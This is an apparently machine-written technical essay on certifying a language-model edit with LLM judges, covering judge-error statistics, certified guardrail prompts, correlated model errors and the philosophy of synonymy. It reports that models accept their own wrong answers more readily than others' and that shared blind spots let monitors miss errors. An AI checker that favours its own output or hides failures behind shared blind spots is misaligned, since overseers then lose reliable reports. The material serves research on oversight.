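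### A test that allows for judge errors

Judges can also grade the edited model's answers, and then their mistakes affect the estimate of $e$. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this case, where the owner wants to show that the true failure rate is below a limit $\alpha$. People label a small set of answers, and the judge labels both that set and a much larger one. The small set gives the judge's true-positive rate (TPR), the share of wrong answers it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of right answers it flags.

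A model that fails exactly at the limit would have a flagged share of

$$\alpha' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\alpha.$$

The observed share has to fall below $\alpha'$ by a margin that covers sampling error. Write $n_J$ for the number of answers that only the judge labels, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ for the wrong and right answers in the human set. For a 5% risk of passing a model that should fail, the cutoff is

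$$\alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n_J} + \alpha^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1} + (1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0}}.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 5% and people label 1,000 answers, of which 40 are wrong. The judge flags 36 of the 40 wrong answers and 19 of the 960 right ones, or 90% and about 2%. Then $\alpha'$ is 6.4%, and with 10,000 further answers, the cutoff for the judge's flag rate is 5.5%. A model with a true failure rate of about 4.0% would be flagged at that rate. With the 1,000 human labels alone, the observed failure rate would have to be below about 3.9%, so the 10,000 judge verdicts add very little.

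Most of the margin comes from the last term, the uncertainty about how often the judge flags right answers. If the owner knew both rates exactly, the cutoff would be 6.0%, and a model with a true failure rate of about 4.5% could reach it. Feng and colleagues call this loss the oracle gap and prove that it never disappears while the rates are estimates. They also derive when the judge is worth using, since a poor judge can make the test weaker than one based on human labels alone. In their experiments on toxic comments and unsafe answers, a rival method that corrects the judge's average directly, without modeling its two error rates, usually did better than theirs.

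Feng and colleagues claim in their abstract to control the error risk in finite samples, but their theorem is weaker. It limits the risk to the chosen 5% plus a term of unstated size that shrinks as the samples grow. They acknowledge that their normal approximation may lose precision when failures are rare, as an owner hopes they will be. An exact binomial calculation would be safer in that case.

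### Certificates for the judge itself

With a prompted judge, the owner adjusts the prompt instead of a threshold. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that keep the miss rate below a chosen limit while wrongly flagging as few other inputs as possible. Their judges block attacks on AI systems, so a miss is an attack that gets through. For a model edit, a miss would be a rewording that the judge rejects.

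Their simpler method generates 20 candidate prompts, counts each one's misses on labeled attacks, and computes an exact binomial upper bound on its miss rate. It discards any prompt whose bound exceeds the limit, then picks the remaining prompt that lets the most harmless inputs through. As with repeated tests of an edit, trying 20 prompts requires a stricter bound for each. At 95% confidence, certifying a 0.1% miss rate would take about 6,000 in-scope labels per prompt instead of 3,000, even with no misses. The second method rewrites prompts in response to their errors and restricts access to the certification labels so that the search can't simply fit them.

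Every certified prompt stayed within its miss-rate limit on held-out data. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge on one set of attacks, loosening the limit from 10% to 30% raised the share of harmless inputs that got through from 78% to 89%. The simpler method found no certifiable prompt in 4 of 12 settings. These limits are 100 to 300 times higher than a 0.1% miss rate, and the certificates hold with 90% confidence. The results therefore show that the method works, but not that it can certify a judge good enough for an edit.

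An owner who fine-tunes a judge normally has to keep some labels out of training to test it. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, avoid this with PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a trained model's error on new inputs using the same labels that trained it. They fine-tune a small add-on to an existing safety judge, round its numbers to a few possible values, and compress the result. The bound combines the judge's error on the training labels with a penalty that grows with the add-on's length in bits and shrinks with the number of labels. A short add-on can't have memorized many labels, so good performance on them probably carries over to new inputs.

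The penalty is severe for ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA, a standard method, produced add-ons of 0.8 million to 28 million bits, and the bound on their error was 100%, even with 300,567 labeled examples. A version whose add-ons can be as short as 80 bits lowered the bound to between 16.9% and 22.6% on the same data, but its measured error was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than LoRA's. By the paper's formula, an 80-bit add-on that made no errors on the smallest dataset, which had 792 labels, would have a bound of about 8%. If 792 labels were kept out of training and the add-on made no errors on them, the bound would be about 0.4%, so reusing training labels makes the bound much looser.

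These bounds also cover total error, but an edit requires separate bounds on missed in-scope queries and wrongly accepted out-of-scope ones. If 1% of queries are in scope, a judge that rejects everything has an error rate of 1%, well below a 17% bound, but a miss rate of 100%. Even if the owner certified the judge on a sample in which half the questions were in scope, a 17% bound on total error would allow a miss rate of up to 34%.

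### When future inputs differ from the sample

Every method here assumes that future inputs resemble the labeled sample. Jawad and colleagues warn that a change in the users, the mix of attacks or the judge model can invalidate their certificate. Lamb and colleagues require a new calculation if the system the judge monitors changes or people start sending it different prompts.

Cui and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption fails. One of their caches learned its threshold from the first 10% of a stream of queries, with a 1% limit on wrong answers, and then kept it fixed. The queries were sorted by class, so later ones differed from the first 10%. By the end, 11.4% to 12.5% of queries had received wrong answers.

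Two changes are likely for the prime minister edit. More people may ask the question, perhaps during an election. The judge's error rates can then stay the same while false acceptances fall as a share of edited answers, from 51% when 100 of 10,000 queries are in scope to 9% when 1,000 are. People may also change how they ask, which can raise the miss rate, and the old labels would not show the increase.

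Continued checking can catch some of this. Cui and colleagues' cache sends a random 20% of the queries it would have answered from storage to the language model, to check whether the stored answer would have been right. Each error found implies about four more among the unchecked queries. The estimate is unbiased whatever order the queries arrive in, and the cache stayed within its limit in all 15 combinations of data and limit. But it identifies errors using the labels it receives, which for search queries were looser than people's judgments. For an edit, people would have to replace the old model as the checker, and they would have to sample rejected queries too.

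How quickly the checks reveal a change depends on how the owner scores errors and correct results. *Many Steps into One* analyzes a running score that never drops below zero and triggers an alarm at a set level. Suppose the error rate jumps from 5% to 25%. Adding 7 for each error and subtracting 1 for each correct result detects the jump after about 41 checks, with a false alarm about once in 160,000 checks. Giving errors and correct results equal weight takes 5.7 times as long. If people check 1% of accepted questions, about 4,100 go by before even the faster rule raises an alarm, and roughly 1,000 of those get the wrong answer.

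## Whether using one model to bound another is circular

Nobody could define which questions ask who the UK prime minister is, so the owner used one language model as a judge to identify them and then tested the edited model against its decisions. Critics who call this circular may mean any of four things. The edited model may help choose the questions it has to answer. The judge and the edited model may fail to recognize the same questions. The same judge may both select the test questions and grade the answers. Or it may be impossible to verify the judge without the definition it replaced.

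An owner can avoid letting the edited model choose its own questions and avoid using one judge for both jobs. Shared blind spots are harder to remove, though people can measure them. The missing definition permanently limits the claim that an edit covers every question with the same meaning, but it doesn't affect a claim about the questions a particular judge accepts.

### When the edited model helps choose its own questions

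In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) trained a network to predict the weight changes for each edit. They needed paraphrases, but one of their datasets had none and the other had them for only 30% of its questions. So they translated each input into German and back to get 25 candidates, and dropped every candidate on which the unedited model's prediction differed from its prediction on the original input. They used the remaining paraphrases to test the edits and to train some versions of the editor.

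This filter treats two inputs as equivalent if the old model gives them the same output, so it can keep inputs the edit should not cover. The old model answers "Keir Starmer" both to the edited question and to "Who was UK prime minister at the start of 2026?", so the filter would keep the second question if the translator produced it. In the fact-checking half of the study, the only outputs were true and false, so a claim could easily keep its label even if its meaning changed.

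The filter also removes genuine rewordings that the old model handled inconsistently. Suppose the old model answers "Keir Starmer" to 80 of 100 genuine rewordings and something else to the other 20. The edited model answers "Andy Burnham" to 76 of the 80 but only 8 of the 20. The success rate is then 95% on the filtered set but 84% on all 100.

It is unclear how much the filter affected the published results. On question answering, all nine methods and variants did better on human-written paraphrases than on machine-made ones. The basic version of the editor scored 92.1% on the human-written paraphrases and 86.5% on the machine-made ones. De Cao and colleagues suspect that some machine-made paraphrases were not equivalent or not fluent. If so, the filter let bad paraphrases through, but we still don't know how many difficult good ones it removed.

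A separate judge avoids this problem because its verdict on a pair doesn't depend on the edited model. The problem returns if the region depends on the edited model's internal states. An edit could then satisfy its specification by making the model recognize fewer rewordings, since that would shrink the region.

Prompting the same model as a judge in a fresh conversation isn't a good substitute for using a different model. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models check wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model wrote each answer. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models'. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each writer's errors were, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for their own. If a model accepts 20% of other models' errors, those ratios imply it accepts about 37%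 to 68% of its own.

### Why shared blind spots are hard to see

Even two separate models may fail on the same wordings. Suppose the judge misses 5% of genuine rewordings and the edited model gives the old answer to 5% of them. If the errors are independent, both happen on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of rewordings. If they coincide completely, both happen on 5%. For a correlation $\rho$ between the two kinds of error, the share is

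$$0.05^2 + \rho \times 0.05 \times 0.95.$$

The next table also shows what the failure rate would be if a test used only the rewordings the judge accepts. The three middle correlations come from 2026 measurements described below.

| Correlation of errors | Both models err | Failure rate among accepted rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5.0% |
| 0.07 | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| 0.39 | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| 0.56 | 2.9% | 2.2% |
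| 1 | 5% | 0% |

The edited model fails on 5% of rewordings in every row, but the test result improves as the overlap grows because the judge removes more of the failures before the test. In the last row, the edit could be proved correct over the whole judged region even though one user in twenty would still get the old answer.

Shared errors can also hide false acceptances. If the judge accepts "Who was the UK prime minister in 2025?" and the edited model correctly answers "Keir Starmer", the verifier returns a counterexample, and a person can see that the judge was wrong. If the edited model makes the same mistake as the judge and answers "Andy Burnham", the verifier returns no counterexample for that question to reveal the error.

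The earlier bound on the average failure rate still holds in every row of the table, provided that people rather than another model measured the miss rate, because it already counts every missed question as a failure. Shared blind spots undermine the more optimistic argument that the edited model will probably handle whatever the judge misses.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this with a measure of the same form as Cohen's kappa. The measure uses the probabilities that the models give to each answer and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even though the paper compared only models from different developers.

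Nine of the models also judged 39 others' free-text answers to exam questions without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, and the average correlation between similarity and marks was 0.84. This was partly because the more similar models were often more accurate, but after controlling for accuracy the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, one Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model as right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

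Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. These percentages measure how often models agree when both fail, not how often both fail. The second rate is more relevant to paraphrase judges, because a judge can give only one wrong verdict on each pair of texts.

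Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated language models' errors are on entailment. Nine models from seven families labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

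Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, and the models' error rates were 28% to 36%, so this was a much harder test than ordinary paraphrases. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models provided only as much information as 2.7 independent ones, so disagreement among people doesn't explain most of the overlap.

Newer models are more accurate but don't seem more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

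These studies all compared models on the same task. But a judge compares two questions while the edited model answers one, and none of the studies measured how much errors on those two tasks overlap. The overlap could be smaller because the tasks differ, or large because unusual wording makes both harder. To measure this overlap for an actual edit, the owner can have people collect rewordings of the question, then count how often the judge rejects one that the edited model also gets wrong.

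### Choosing a more independent judge

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* calls it crucial to train the specification network on different data, and also recommends giving it a different architecture and different training settings where possible. This is sensible advice, but the evidence suggests it only partly solves the problem for language models.

*SynthAVE* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families in a panel of 21 judge configurations for labeling online products. If two judges each erred 5% of the time, choosing the second from a different family would lower the rate at which both err from 2.8% to 1.9%. Kohli found a smaller difference, about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them. On the 349-model leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage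 points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. Pairs that shared neither still agreed far more often than chance. A preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues also suggests that a different architecture may not be enough.

Results for a pair of models can conflict. Across 62 tasks, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while several other leading models averaged 0.90 with one another. On Kohli's entailment pairs, versions of Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation of any two models, at 0.60. An owner therefore can't choose an independent judge by its developer or rely on a correlation measured on another task.

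A less capable judge may be more independent, but it also makes more errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.07 between frontier models and smaller open-weight ones, and the smaller models were right only 66% of the time on the same comparisons. Suppose a judge misses 34% of rewordings and its errors have a correlation of 0.07 with those of an edited model that fails on 5%. Both would fail on about 2.4% of rewordings, hardly better than the 2.9% for a judge with a 5% miss rate and a correlation of 0.56. The region would also be much smaller, since it would leave out a third of the rewordings.

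Adding judges has limited value too. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, a standard formula estimates how many independent judges would provide the same amount of information:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

Kohli's nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more with the same correlation would not raise that number above about 2.6. The best single judge did about as well as the majority vote on one entailment dataset and better on the other two.

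Whichever judge the owner chooses, the test sample matters. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a checker can do very well on random errors and still accept many of the errors that the model it checks tends to make. It therefore recommends testing a checker on that model's own errors instead of synthetic ones. For the prime minister edit, people should search without the judge for wordings on which the edited model fails, then count how many of them the judge rejects.

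### Using one judge to select questions and mark answers

An owner who already has a judge may also want to use it to mark the edited model's answers. A proof with a single fixed answer doesn't need a judge for marking, because the verifier compares the output with "Andy Burnham". But if the edited model writes freely, somebody has to decide whether an answer like "Burnham, since July" is correct.

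In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of deciding whether a statement belongs with those of other AI agents, including asking GPT-4o. They also used GPT-4o to measure how harmful the statements were. They warn that GPT-4o's errors therefore affect both sides of the comparison and that readers should interpret its results "with that circularity in mind". No human labels supported the measurements, and they describe checking GPT-4o against about 100 such labels as a prerequisite for treating its harm scores as real measurements.

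In the earlier test with 10,000 rewordings and 10,000 lookalikes, the judge accepted 9,500 of the rewordings and 200 of the lookalikes. Suppose the edited model answers "Andy Burnham" to all 9,700. If the same judge marks the answers and treats every accepted question as equivalent to the original, the score is 100%. People would mark the 200 answers to lookalikes wrong and give a score of 97.9%. Neither score includes the 500 rewordings that the judge rejected. If the model gives the old answer to all of those, it succeeds on only 95% of the rewordings.

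A second model can do the marking, but its errors may overlap with the judge's. Labels that look independent can have the same problem. Kohli avoided one popular benchmark because GPT-4o and Claude had helped produce some of its labels, and the study tested models from those families.

Marking also gets harder as models improve. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) found that a fixed checker missed more errors as the model it checked became more capable, and attributed this to subtler mistakes. An owner has good reason to use one judge for years to define the region, since the wording of a question doesn't become subtler when the edited model improves, but using the same judge that long to mark the answers is less sensible.

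### The missing definition of sameness

Checking the judge against human labels doesn't prove that it is right on every pair. Such a proof would need a formal definition of when two questions have the same meaning, and that definition would make the judge unnecessary. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* makes a similar point about stop signs. If someone could describe all of them in terms of pixels, a program could follow the description and nobody would need to train a detector. Checking the judge against a second judge doesn't solve the problem, because the second would need checking too.

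The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that anyone could give a satisfactory definition of synonymy. His "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) discusses statements that are supposed to be true by meaning alone, such as "No bachelor is married." Replacing "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man" turns this statement into a truth of logic, so explaining why it is true depends on explaining what makes two expressions synonymous.

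Quine considered several answers. Dictionary definitions don't help, because their writers report synonyms that already exist. Another proposal is that two expressions are synonymous if swapping them never makes a true statement false. But if every creature with a heart also has kidneys, and the reverse, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" pass this test in a language that only describes how things are, although they differ in meaning.

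The test can separate them if the language includes the word "necessarily". All bachelors are necessarily unmarried men, but it isn't necessary in the same sense that creatures with hearts have kidneys. Quine objected that we understand this use of "necessarily" only if we already understand what it is for a statement to be true by its meaning, so the explanation relies on the idea it was meant to explain.

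The same difficulty affects the prime minister question. Suppose a law made every prime minister First Lord of the Treasury and barred anyone else from the post. "Who is the UK prime minister?" and "Who is First Lord of the Treasury?" would then always have the same answer, but most people would say they are about different offices. We would probably explain this by saying that Parliament could have separated the two posts, which again relies on what could have been the case. Bidirectional entailment doesn't provide an independent definition either, because it explains equivalence through entailment, and the people who label the training examples use their understanding of the sentences to decide what entails what.

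H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson replied in "In Defense of a Dogma" (1956) that Quine's standard for an explanation was too strict, since many useful notions have no definition outside a family of related terms. They also pointed out that people largely agree when they apply such notions to new cases, not just memorized ones. In one of their examples, someone says that a three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult part of logic. We don't believe it, but we know what would convince us. If the person instead says that the child is an adult, we suspect that they are using the words in some other sense. They added that if it makes no sense to say that two sentences have the same meaning, it is hard to see how it could make sense to say that a sentence has a meaning at all.

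Agreement alone doesn't settle the philosophical dispute, because a defender of Quine could say that people once agreed fairly well about who was a witch. But a judge only has to predict how people will classify new pairs, and Quine's argument doesn't rule that out. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, annotators accepted 92% to 98% of the filtered paraphrases, applying a shared notion to questions they had not seen. Quine's doubts matter more where people disagree. If half the annotators think "Who runs Britain?" is the same question and half don't, there may be no further fact for a better judge to discover.

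### What a fixed judge allows others to check

A guarantee over the judged region is the conditional claim that if a judge with specified weights, prompt and threshold accepts a question, the edited model answers "Andy Burnham". This claim doesn't need a theory of meaning. The judge's verdicts don't depend on the edited model's answers, so the claim can be false, and anyone with the judge and the edited model can refute it by finding an accepted question that gets another answer.

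A critic can also show that the region is wrong without running the edited model, for example by finding that the judge rejects "Who's the PM of Britain atm?"

The argument becomes circular if the owner then claims that the edit covers every question with the same meaning and offers only the judge's verdicts as evidence. Human labels provide evidence from outside the two models. We can use them to estimate how often the judge is wrong on a given kind of question, as in the earlier calculations. They also end the regress in practice, because people can label a pair without formally defining meaning.

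People share blind spots too, though apparently fewer than models do. Kohli estimates that ten annotators provided as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the nine models. Someone who distrusts the labels can have other people label the same questions, then recalculate the judge's error rates.
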